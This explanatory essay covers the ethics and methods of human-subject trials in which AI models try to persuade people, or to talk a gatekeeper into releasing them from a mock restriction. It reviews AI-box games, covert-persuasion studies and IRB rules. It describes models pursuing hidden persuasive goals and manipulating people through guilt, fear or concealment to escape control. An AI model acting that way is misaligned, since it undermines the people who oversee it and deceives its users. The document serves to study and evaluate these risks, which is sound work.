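# Selecting, briefing and protecting human participants in AI escape and persuasion trials

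## What escape and persuasion trials ask of the people in them

An escape trial tests whether an AI model can talk a person into lifting a mock restriction on it. One participant, the gatekeeper, can grant or refuse the model's release. A persuasion trial measures how far talking with a model changes what people believe or do. Developers and government institutes run these studies to learn how much influence a model could have over its users and over the staff who supervise it. Google DeepMind published results of this kind alongside its Gemini 3 model, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) sets out the methods behind them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions a further worry, that an AI system with the wrong objectives could sway the people who audit it.

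Escape and persuasion trials ask participants to talk with an AI system that someone has built or instructed to change their minds, whereas most studies ask people to do a task or answer questions. If the system succeeds, the participant will have believed or done something that they did not believe or intend at the start of the session. That is an odd thing to ask of a stranger, even in a paid half-hour session.

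In a hypothetical trial, a laboratory recruits adults to guard a mock release button for 30 minutes each while exchanging messages with a model. In one group the model tries to get participants to release it, and in the other it only chats. Pressing the button has no effect outside the study. People also press buttons out of boredom and curiosity, so the laboratory can measure the effect of the model's efforts only by comparing the two groups.

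### Four designs, by what the target knows

In an escape game, the gatekeeper knows nearly everything, including that the other party wants out and will argue for its release, and that refusing is always an option. The AI-box games that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played in 2002 set this pattern, with a human playing the AI.

A persuasion trial with consent resembles an opinion survey with a conversation in the middle. In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with either a model or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and a comparison group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. People who answer the same question before and after an argument can probably guess what the researchers are studying.

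Someone who consents to a persuasion trial may guess that the chatbot has a side without ever being told so. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) reused the most effective prompt from an earlier UK experiment by Hackenburg's group. That prompt instructs the model to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that it is trying to persuade.

In a manipulation trial with a hidden goal, researchers deliberately conceal the model's goal from participants, who know they are in a study but not what the model is meant to do. Akbulut and colleagues gave their model covert aims in conversations about public policy, finance and health. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), the concealment lasted two months. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that argued against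 their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.

People targeted in a covert field test have not agreed to take part and do not know that a study exists. University of Zurich researchers ran such a test when they used undisclosed AI accounts to argue with users of a Reddit debating forum. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines that test through the comments the accounts posted.

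The laboratory with the button could run an escape game by telling gatekeepers that the model will try to get out. This would measure what the model can do to people who are on guard. If the laboratory told them only that they will mind a button while they chat, it would be running a hidden-goal trial, which measures what the model can do to people who have no particular reason to be on guard.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and consent

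Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour. They treat manipulation as the harmful kind, which deliberately bypasses or degrades a person's capacity to reason. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them instead. The two sources disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion, but this matters little because both identify it by whether the influence works through the person's reasoning.

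The line between manipulation and legitimate persuasion is hard to find in a transcript. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle reviews attempts to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Read strictly, the definition includes hypnosis and subliminal messages but misses nagging and guilt trips, which people notice as they happen. Read loosely, it also includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Other philosophers define manipulation by hidden influence or hidden intent, but this misses the teenager who openly nags a parent for a phone.

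Knowing whether a model hid its goal is therefore not enough to tell whether a conversation was manipulative. A model can hide its goal and still offer only sound arguments, or openly ask for its release while making the gatekeeper feel guilty. The practical solution is to list, before the first session, which behaviours will count as manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues chose eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency.

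In research ethics, deception means that a researcher deliberately gives participants a false belief about the study. Falsehoods that the model tells during the conversation are separate, and a trial can have either without the other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a clear case of deception, in which the researchers told some participants that they were talking with another person when a language model wrote every reply. Incomplete disclosure is milder, since the researcher withholds something but says nothing false. A laboratory withholds information if its instructions to gatekeepers omit the model's goal of being released, but it deceives them if it assures them that the model has no goals.

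Consent is a person's agreement to take part, given with enough knowledge to make it a real choice. Deception reduces that knowledge, and manipulation interferes with the choice itself. Noggle reports that medical ethicists widely hold that manipulated consent is not valid. In an escape trial, a gatekeeper can agree before the session to let the model try to manipulate them. But if the gatekeeper agrees partway through to stay longer or give up part of the fee, the model has already been trying to manipulate them, so a careful researcher would not rely on that agreement.

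Researchers owe participants a debriefing after the session, in which they explain what they hid and why and offer some help with any remaining effects. Corrective debriefing is the part that tries to undo false beliefs the study created.

### Harm from the process, harm from the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, and in their view manipulation always causes it because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that goes against their interests.

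The researchers measured the process by the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of the eight cues. They measured the outcome by changes in what participants believed and did, compared with people who had only read a set of one-sided information cards. In the policy conversations, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate used cues in 30.3% of its replies, against 8.8% for a model that had a covert goal but no such instructions. The rates at which participants changed their minds did not differ significantly between the two groups.

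So a trial that changes nobody's mind may still have wronged people. In the trial by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, eight weeks of covert argument moved participants' views by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The harm from that outcome is close to nil, but the small effect does not settle whether it was acceptable to give people an assistant with a concealed purpose for two months. The law does not help much either, because Article 5 of the EU's AI Act covers manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and no competent trial should come near that level.

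A participant can also enjoy a conversation that leaves them worse off, so satisfaction is poor evidence that no harm occurred. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), researchers had models argue for or against conspiracy theories, with permission to lie. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. Participants who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard arguments against one, and they ended up trusting AI more. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, which suggests that debriefing can help.

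Pressing the mock button releases nothing, so the outcome of the trial poses little risk to the gatekeeper. The strain comes mostly from spending thirty minutes with a model that may use guilt or fear to persuade them, and possibly from embarrassment afterwards if they gave in.

### Why simulated people cannot take their place

Akbulut and colleagues object to using a second language model in place of the human target, although doing so is cheap and spares people an unpleasant and possibly harmful experience. They argue that manipulation takes two parties, and an attempt succeeds only if a human being changes their view. When a simulated gatekeeper presses the button, it only generates text about doing so, and no person has been persuaded.

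Their data show that the manipulating model also behaves differently with simulated users. They generated policy dialogues in which a language model played users with varying expertise and resistance. With explicit instructions to manipulate, the tested model used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to these simulated users, compared with 30.3% for real participants. With only the covert goal, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think the likely cause is that real and simulated participants interact differently. A laboratory that relied on simulation would therefore have estimated a rate of manipulation more than double the rate real participants experienced. The simulation did rank the two conditions correctly, and the most common cues were the same.

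Simulated targets can respond to pressure differently from people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares users' actual next messages with simulated ones in real conversations where an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT model, pushed back after 27.1% of both. It reacted largely to whether the assistant seemed correct, and even disputed endorsements of the position it was supposed to hold. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to the human pattern, and the human figures are only observational because Huang did not randomise the challenges. Still, a gatekeeper has to hold a position under pressure, so a simulator that fact-checks instead is a poor stand-in. Real users also left the conversation more often after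 a challenge, while the simulators seldom left at all.

Replacing human targets with a bot can reverse the result of a persuasion trial. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), persuaders tried to steer a target towards one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. One target was a bot that responded only to relevant information. When persuaders could not see the bot's knowledge and preferences, OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, while humans did moderately well. Against human targets, o3 beat the human persuaders, though its lead was statistically significant only when it could see what the target knew and valued. A safety team that tested o3 only on the bot in this way would have underestimated its ability to persuade people.

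Better simulators might fix this for familiar situations. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) acknowledges that model answers match human ones across a variety of experiments, but presents evidence that models react differently from people when small changes of wording alter the meaning, and argues that they fail in scenarios too far from their training data. Escape trials are probably such a scenario, since few people outside fiction have guarded a button against an AI trying to escape. Simulated gatekeepers are useful in rehearsal for finding broken instructions and alarming model behaviour before a person encounters either, but the trial's result has to come from human participants.

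### Protection changes the measurement

Escape and persuasion trials need human participants, who need protection. But the usual protections (warning participants, keeping the stakes low and making it easy to leave) can each change the behaviour the researchers want to measure.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the effect of warnings directly by having 1,500 UK adults talk with the same persuasive chatbot and varying only what they told participants about it. Attitudes moved 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including its stance, its method and the order to conceal its aim. Participants who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly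 angrier. An honest briefing therefore does not seem to upset people much, but it removes about half of the persuasive effect.

The label probably did nothing because it told people nothing: 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, recognised that they had talked with an AI. Beliefs about the partner can matter when they really differ. In the studies that Tomaino describes, participants who believed they were talking with an AI argued less than those who believed they were talking with a person, and the model persuaded them more. (Earlier work that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite found persuasion similar under both beliefs, so this one is unsettled.)

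How much a warning damages a trial depends on whom the participants represent. If they stand in for members of the public who don't know a chatbot is steering them, warning them makes the result too low. Staff guarding a restricted system would already know that it might try to escape, so forewarned participants give the relevant result for them. Researchers can therefore usually tell participants more in an escape trial than in a persuasion trial.

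Low stakes are a harder problem to solve. Akbulut and colleagues hold that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, and they accept that this makes their study less like real life. With a mock button, a gatekeeper may give in just to see what happens. Nobody has a safe way to make the decision to release an AI real, but researchers can do this for some other choices. Hackenburg and colleagues measured real-money donations to Save the Children and found the AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising them.

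An easy exit is different, because people leave conversations in ordinary life. Persuasion trials often require a minimum number of exchanges, two in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and five in the one by Akbulut and colleagues. In the study by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, against one point for the eight weeks of stealth persuasion. They conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the danger, since a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation. Letting participants leave may thus make a trial more realistic as well as kinder. But gatekeepers who quit are probably resisting more than most, so if the laboratory drops them from its results, the model will look more persuasive than it was.

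## What the AI-box games agreed with their gatekeepers

Gatekeepers in the AI-box games could not leave early, because they promised to keep talking for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, by text in a private chat channel, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. Apart from the two-hour minimum, the players' only rule was that the conversations would stay secret. Yudkowsky was to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in, but both let him out.

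Yudkowsky reported the results on 6 July 2002 in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, and also published a suggested protocol for future games. He later played three more games that he never added to the protocol page. People had started offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, so these gatekeepers stood to lose money by giving in. Yudkowsky checked that they could afford the loss. He won the first of the three games, lost the other two and stopped playing. By his own account, he won three of the five games overall.

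### The protocol as a consent agreement

Yudkowsky wrote the protocol after his games with Russell and McFadzean. They had agreed to stay for the game and keep quiet about it, but they had nothing in writing about how he could treat them. Yudkowsky says he followed the AI player's half of the rules in both games anyway.

Under the protocol, the AI player may promise the gatekeeper anything inside the fiction but may not offer or threaten anything outside it. For example, the player may not offer the gatekeeper a $100 side payment or hire thugs. This rule protects the gatekeeper and makes the result more meaningful, since a win by bribery would show only that the gatekeeper could be bribed. It may also make the game easier for the gatekeeper to win than a real confrontation, because a real AI system could have real things to offer.

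Release must also be knowing and voluntary. The game continues if the AI player tricks the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase in answer to another question, or if the gatekeeper accepts something a real AI could obviously use to escape, such as a limited internet connection. This stops gatekeepers from losing by accident, but it excludes every escape they allow without realising it, which a security team would also want to know about. A laboratory with a mock button could ask gatekeepers to confirm that they mean to release the model, and count accidental presses separately.

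The gatekeeper agrees in advance to almost any treatment during the conversation, including lies and manipulation. The protocol exempts the AI player from the ethical constraints that usually govern persuasion and lists no subjects to avoid. In return, the gatekeeper may resist by any means, including illogical replies, flat refusal and stepping out of character.

The gatekeeper also has the final say in any dispute about the rules. When a reader asked what would happen if the AI player lied about following the rules, Yudkowsky answered that the AI wins only if the gatekeeper announces the release, so the AI player can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. Few research participants have that much power over a study. The weakness is that the gatekeeper is the only referee, and the AI player has spent two hours trying to influence the gatekeeper's judgement.

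### The duty to stay

Gatekeepers must stay engaged until the agreed time is up. They may not turn away and listen to music, or announce that any argument for release will trigger the AI's destruction. This rule benefits only the AI player, since any gatekeeper could otherwise win by ignoring the screen. It probably also makes persuasion look easier than it would be against a guard who can walk off or ask a colleague.

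The protocol also conflicts with the usual rule that research participants may withdraw at any time. Its only emergency provision lets the AI player concede if a drastic real-world situation requires trust between the players. Gatekeepers may not talk to friends during the game, and they must treat a phone call in which the AI player vouches for the AI's honesty as a possible tactic. A distressed gatekeeper who keeps to the rules can therefore turn only to the person causing the distress. A laboratory needs someone outside the conversation whom the participant can believe and who can end the session.

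The games had a two-hour minimum and often ran longer. The AI player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper will listen, and Yudkowsky recalled that the McFadzean game took about four hours. Tuxedage, a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong who played a series of games in 2013, played one that lasted five hours. After another gatekeeper left on time, he decided that future opponents should keep at least four hours free. Gatekeepers agreed to the extra time in the middle of a game, when their consent was no longer reliable. A fixed end time avoids this problem but misses any persuasion that takes longer.

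Tuxedage held gatekeepers to a stricter duty to engage than Yudkowsky, whose rules let them type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse Facebook during the game. Tuxedage banned both, explaining in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that empty replies were contrary to the spirit of the game and that multitasking broke immersion. The bans make sense for measurement, because a game can't test persuasion if the gatekeeper isn't reading. But they also remove the mildest way for a gatekeeper to rest, so a laboratory could allow pauses and record them.

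One of Tuxedage's gatekeepers, Alexei, negotiated a rule change in the gatekeeper's favour. Under the original rules the AI player decides most facts about the fictional world, and Alexei feared that Tuxedage could invent facts that left him no choice. They agreed that the gatekeeper would decide them instead. Alexei did not let the AI out, and afterwards he was convinced that he would have lost under the original rules. If he was right, this change decided the result, so it would be a mistake to add up games played under different rules as if they were repeats of one experiment.

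### Secrecy

Both players must agree before either reveals anything about the game beyond its outcome. Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that people who read a transcript would decide the arguments would not have worked on them. He added that he did not want anyone else to learn the method.

The worry about readers had some basis. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) described a game openly, and one reader commented that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did if they were concerned about an unfriendly AI.

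Secrecy also protects the players. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the software engineer Datawitch reports following the secrecy rule at first because it was the default. Datawitch came to endorse it, having said things in the game that were not for publication, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without an expectation of privacy.

The AI-box rule binds both players to confidentiality, whereas confidentiality in research normally binds only the researchers. A gatekeeper who felt mistreated could not tell even a friend what had happened without the AI player's permission. This is the worst term in the agreement, and a laboratory does not need to copy it.

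Secrecy also makes the other rules impossible to check. Nobody outside the game can tell whether the AI player offered a bribe or whether the release was voluntary. Ron Garret, a critic of the games, considers a secret PayPal payment by far the most probable explanation for a win, and calls secret experimental protocols "anathema to science". He is probably too confident about the bribe, though outsiders can judge this only from indirect evidence. Yudkowsky later played for much larger sums and lost twice, which would be odd for someone who had won by collusion.

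Later players found partial remedies. Tuxedage beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, then gave the logs to the gatekeeper from an earlier game, who confirmed that both players had followed the rules. Alexei did the same for a game against an anonymous gatekeeper. These readers were fellow players, and they could not tell from a chat log whether a payment had been made elsewhere. One commenter on Datawitch's post suggested that a trusted third party read the logs and publish only a few facts, such as whether the AI player had bribed the gatekeeper.

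A laboratory can easily keep transcripts from the public, show them to an independent reviewer, and let participants say what they like about their own sessions. If a model uses a method that looks dangerous to spread, the laboratory could ask participants not to publish it, provided they can still discuss it with the ethics committee, a doctor or someone close to them.

Researchers can withhold information from participants and still make their procedure public. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether their conversation partner was human or AI, but they preregistered all four studies (publicly fixing the plan in advance), obtained informed consent and published their methods.

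### Who volunteered

Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing as a way to contain a superhuman AI and who said they could not imagine how such an AI could persuade them. They were the right opponents for settling the argument over boxing, but they were less suited to giving informed consent because the policy selected people who expected the experience to be easy.

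Tuxedage asked his gatekeepers for predictions. SoundLogic had played before and won every time. He gave Tuxedage a 1% chance of winning, raised that to 10% after hearing about earlier games, and lost. Alexei put the chance at 2%, and the anonymous gatekeeper put it below 1%. Both held out, but both said that they had come close to giving in. SoundLogic and the anonymous gatekeeper also thought a real superhuman AI less likely to beat them than to beat an average person: 30% against 70% for SoundLogic, and 50% against 80% for the other. (Tuxedage was no better at forecasting. He gave himself 90% and 85% in the two games he lost.)

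Someone who agrees to a session because refusing to release the AI seems easy has not really understood what they are agreeing to. Yudkowsky had thought his own games were an ethical way to use every means of persuasion he had against a willing opponent. He later wrote that the gatekeepers probably had not understood what that meant, and so had not really given informed consent.

Money later affected who played. The people who offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars seemed to him more curious than convinced. Tuxedage picked the highest bidders as opponents, and the two he lost to had each agreed to pay $300 to play and another $750 if he won. Research participants are normally paid, whereas these people were paying for an experience they wanted, so their willingness to put up with it is a poor guide to what a paid stranger would tolerate.

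### How the players felt afterwards

Gatekeepers found the games hard whether or not they released the AI. Datawitch, who gave in after about four hours, compared the game to a social marathon and afterwards sat with head on desk until the other player knocked at the door. The gatekeeper in Tuxedage's first game never released Tuxedage, who played the AI, but called the experience "emotionally wrecking" and did not expect to play again soon. A laboratory that checked only on participants who released the AI would have missed this gatekeeper.

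Other gatekeepers enjoyed their games. Alexei called his a "mind-trip" and considered the $300 well spent. SoundLogic thought the display of manipulation was worth the $40 he had lost. But when Tuxedage told him about a method he had held in reserve, SoundLogic said he would have been seriously upset with Tuxedage for a long time if he had used it. Tuxedage collected and published most of these accounts himself, and he wondered whether gatekeepers who had paid to play were rationalising the purchase.

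Playing the AI was also distressing. After losing, Tuxedage felt bad for days, and some of the tactics he had prepared disgusted him. Yudkowsky wrote that a loss ruined that day and the next, and that he stopped playing partly because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. After beating SoundLogic, Tuxedage spent almost as long on what he called aftercare as he had on the game, making sure SoundLogic was all right and explaining what had happened. Using a language model as the AI spares a human player the distress, but nobody will provide the aftercare unless the laboratory assigns someone to do it.

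The games also changed what gatekeepers believed about real AI. SoundLogic raised his estimate of the chance that a superhuman AI could persuade him from 30% to at least 99%, and of the chance that someone would build human-level AI this century from 40% to 60%. The anonymous gatekeeper, despite having won, raised the estimated chance of losing to a superhuman AI from 50% to above 80%. An escape trial may therefore unintentionally change participants' views on AI risk, and the people who run it often have strong views on that subject.

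### What five games can prove

The two games of 2002 are the best documented, with messages in a public archive. The AI player won both, which gives an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval of 16% to 100% for the AI player's true success rate. The lower limit is the rate at which two straight wins would happen only 2.5% of the time (0.158 × 0.158 ≈ 0.025). Adding Yudkowsky's three later games gives three wins in five and an interval of 15% to 95%, which is barely narrower. Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because the calculation treats the games as repeats under the same conditions, and applying the result to other people would require a random sample of gatekeepers.

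Such a record also can't show what makes gatekeepers resist. Yudkowsky won both games played for little money and only one of the three played for more, but if his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, he would still have won both of the first kind 30% of the time. The results are therefore weak support for some readers' inference that having money at stake protects people.

Games played by people other than Yudkowsky do not help much, because nobody knows how many there have been. The protocol suggested announcing each game and its stake publicly beforehand, but players did not always do so. Datawitch told only a few friends. A reader who had won as gatekeeper suspected that people who win as expected seldom report it. Some games with the expected result are reported, however. *ai box experiment are people still interested* describes a game under Tuxedage's rules, with no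 money at stake, in which its author played the AI and lost. Tuxedage put his own record at three wins and three losses, which seems to include a game he won as gatekeeper.

Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence" and did not claim to have measured how often gatekeepers give in. People had told him that they could not imagine anything an AI might say that would convince them, and he wanted to show that they were wrong. If even one such person releases the AI, that refutes the claim that nobody with a firm resolve would ever give in. Self-selection does not weaken this argument, because a counterexample need not be typical and the most confident gatekeepers are the ones to test.

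It matters whether the gatekeepers were as committed as they said. Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, asked what they had imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed that outsiders question them in public before a game, and Yudkowsky said he would suggest this the next time. Every gatekeeper knew that typing a phrase would not release anything. The one who let Yudkowsky out in a high-stakes game later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods, and that he still supported boxing. SoundLogic, when asked whether he stood by his decision, said that after some thought he did not. Neither man seems to have come away believing that release was right. That should not reassure a security team much, because a guard who changes his mind afterward has still let the AI out.

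Secrecy weakens the defence more than self-selection does. One case is enough only if people know why the gatekeeper gave in, and without a transcript they cannot tell whether the gatekeeper yielded to the AI player's words, took a bribe, got bored or wanted the public to take AI risk more seriously. Still, some people who felt sure they could hold out in a text game probably did give in to another human being, since several unconnected pairs of players reported this and at least one outside reader checked a log. That is a good reason to distrust anyone's confidence that they can resist, including a participant's on a consent form, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a guard with something real to lose would release a model.

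## Ethics review and the rules on deceiving participants

The players of the AI-box games agreed on the terms between themselves, without seeking anyone's permission. A university researcher who wanted to repeat the games would normally need approval from an ethics committee, which reviews research on people before it starts. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). A company that funded the same trial itself might not need anyone's approval.

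### Who must seek review

The main US regulation is the Common Rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1991 and revised in 2017. It requires IRB approval and informed consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Each agency prints the text in its own regulations. The Social Security Administration's *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?* covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates.

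Whether the Common Rule applies to a trial depends on the trial's link to the government, not on how risky it is. A laboratory that runs the mock-button trial on a federal grant has to follow the rule, but the rule usually does not apply if an AI company pays for the trial and runs it with its own staff, even if the company treats the gatekeepers more harshly.

A company's study can still require ethics review. Many universities send all research on people to their own IRB regardless of who pays, so a company that works with an academic partner may need IRB approval. The Common Rule also leaves state law in force, and since 2002 Maryland has required all research on people in the state to follow the federal rules. Journals often refuse studies that had no ethics review, but this matters little to a company that publishes its results in its own documents.

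Even with federal money, a company might say that it is testing a product rather than doing research. The Common Rule defines research as an investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a private check on one model arguably doesn't fit that definition. The argument is much weaker when the company publishes its method for others to use, as Akbulut and colleagues did.

Under the Common Rule, IRBs also leave aside the long-range effects of applying what a study finds. In *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022), SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health department on research protections, expected most IRBs to read this rule as excluding harm to groups. An IRB would therefore consider the gatekeeper's discomfort during a half-hour session, but probably not whether the published transcripts could teach someone to manipulate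 other people. The laboratory has to handle that risk some other way.

Some organisations have set up their own review. Akbulut and colleagues ran their nine studies, with 10,101 participants, under Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, an internal board chaired by independent academics. They cite the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind the Common Rule, when explaining why they would not induce real harm. Hackenburg and colleagues had approval from both a departmental ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Research Assurance Board of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

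An internal board is not necessarily bad, since members of a university IRB also review their colleagues' research. The Common Rule addresses this conflict of interest by requiring an IRB to have at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution, and by barring the institution's officials from approving a study that the IRB has rejected. Anyone judging a company's board can ask whether it meets the same minimum standards. An independent chair is a good start, but evidence that the board had stopped a study the company wanted to run would be more reassuring.

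### The exemption for benign interventions

Some studies covered by the Common Rule are exempt from most of its requirements. The Social Security Administration's *§ 431.104. Exempt research* includes an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance to take part. An intervention qualifies only if it is brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a "significant adverse lasting impact", and the researcher must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles in noise, and dividing a small sum of money with another person.

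The conditions also limit the data to spoken or written responses (including typed ones) and audiovisual recordings. Researchers must either record the data so that nobody can readily identify the participants, or be confident that a leak would not damage anyone's finances, job prospects or reputation. If they can do neither, an IRB must do a limited review of the privacy arrangements.

Researchers using this exemption can deceive participants about the nature or purposes of the study only if participants authorise the deception. They do this by agreeing to take part after learning that they will be unaware of, or misled about, what the study is for.

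The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes ten questions, which SACHRP approved in 2017, as nonbinding guidance on applying the exemption. They clarify several points that the regulation leaves vague. "Brief" means a few minutes to a few hours within one day. One worked example describes two weeks of nightly music in a nursing home, which is harmless but too long to qualify. The eight weeks of covert argument in the trial by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla would also be too long.

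The Common Rule does not specify who decides whether a study is exempt. Federal guidance recommends that researchers not make the decision themselves, because they have an interest in the outcome.

### Altering consent with an IRB's approval

A trial that does not qualify for the exemption can still use deception, but an IRB has to agree to change what the consent form would normally contain. The conditions come from section 46.116(f) of the federal regulations. The Congressional Research Service gives the first of them, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) gives the other four:

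1. The research poses no more than minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry out the research without the alteration.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information or biological samples, the researchers could not practicably carry it out with unidentifiable ones.
4. The alteration will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare.
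5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers give participants additional relevant information afterwards.

People often misread the second condition. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) tells its researchers to ask whether they could do the study at all without the alteration. A threat to the scientific validity of the results counts, but the inconvenience of asking for consent does not. A persuasion trial with a hidden goal has a good case for meeting this condition, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that showing people the chatbot's instructions cut its effect by about half. An escape game in which gatekeepers know that the model is trying to get out has no such case, because the game works well when they know.

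There is also a limit on what an IRB can alter. It may drop or change particular items, such as the description of the study's purpose, but not the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 46.116 General requirements for informed consent* (2019). One of those requirements is that people receive the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. A reasonable person might well want to know that a chatbot is going to try to make them feel guilty. The researcher can probably satisfy this by describing the experience, for example by warning that the conversation may involve emotional pressure, while holding back what the chatbot is trying to achieve. (An IRB can waive consent entirely under the same five conditions, but researchers who recruit and pay their participants can hardly say that asking them is impracticable.)

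The 2017 revision introduced the exemption, but IRBs could already alter or waive consent under the earlier rule. Both routes were still in force in early October 2026. OHRP, the federal office that oversees the Common Rule, listed no change to the rule itself in its *Announcements & News Releases* for 2025 or for 2026 up to August. But HHS has put a revision on its regulatory agenda. Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that it would widen some exemptions for low-risk studies, allow more flexibility over trivial changes to a study plan and clarify the term "undue influence", which covers improper inducements to take part. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, attacks the plan as deregulation for the benefit of researchers. HHS had not published the wording of the new exemptions, so whether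 persuasion trials would benefit is unclear. A new definition of undue influence could affect how much a laboratory may pay its gatekeepers.

### The button trial under both routes

Suppose the laboratory with the mock button has a federal grant. It can easily meet many of the exemption's conditions because the gatekeepers are adults, the session lasts 30 minutes, and the data are typed messages and a button press. People reveal things about themselves in conversation, so the laboratory should remove identifying details from the transcripts or ask for the limited IRB review.

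Whether the deception clause applies depends on the briefing. If the gatekeepers know that the model will try to escape, nobody has deceived them about the study and the clause does not apply. If the laboratory tells them that their only task is to monitor a button, it must first get them to authorise the deception. The model's lies can also trigger the clause, but only if they concern the nature or purposes of the research. A false claim that the session is over might qualify. The laboratory can avoid this problem by instructing the model never to make claims about the study, or by having participants authorise those lies too.

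The words "harmless", "offensive" and "embarrassing" are harder to apply, because the laboratory does not write the model's messages. HHS accepts ordinary, mild and passing discomfort, including boredom and anxiety about performance. A model that argues for its release with reasons should cause no more than that. A laboratory that instructs the model to use guilt and fear can hardly claim to have no reason to expect an unpleasant session. Researchers who have seen the model humiliate a simulated gatekeeper in rehearsal also have a reason to think it may humiliate a real one.

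Two HHS examples suggest different answers to whether losing to a machine is embarrassing. In one, students try to solve a word puzzle that has no solution. The study is exempt, so failing at a task is evidently acceptable. In the other, a member of the research team poses as a prospective date on a simulated dating app and rejects the students. This study is not exempt, even though the students know that the researchers are hiding something, because many of them would probably feel shame and humiliation, either at the rejection or later when they learned the truth.

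Giving in to a chatbot falls somewhere between the two. It is fairly common. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed the position the AI argued for supported it after the conversation. Telling gatekeepers this afterwards would probably make losing less painful. But their only job was to refuse to release the AI, and some will have told the laboratory beforehand how easy that would be. The harm also depends on who the gatekeeper is. An anonymous online worker loses very little by pressing the button, whereas a security engineer could lose a good deal if their employer finds out.

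Hackenburg and colleagues still detected a change of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale five to ten months after the conversations, which is "lasting" on any ordinary reading. However, the exemption excludes only effects that are likely to be significant, adverse and lasting together. Two points is small, and moving slightly towards one side of a policy debate is not obviously bad for anyone. A few people's views could still have changed a lot despite the small average, so an IRB might reasonably ask for the distribution as well. In an escape trial, the more likely lasting effect is on what gatekeepers believe about AI. SoundLogic, one of the AI-box gatekeepers, was nearly certain afterwards that a superhuman AI could persuade him, and whether that harmed him depends on whether he was right.

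The second route depends mainly on whether the trial poses no more than minimal risk. Half an hour of manipulation by a chatbot does not seem worse than the manipulation people meet in daily life, from salespeople to relatives. But the AI systems that Hackenburg's group tested beat former world debating champions, so the model may be more persuasive than anyone the gatekeeper normally meets. The comparison with daily life should probably be based on how people feel after talking with the model, which the laboratory can find out in a small pilot.

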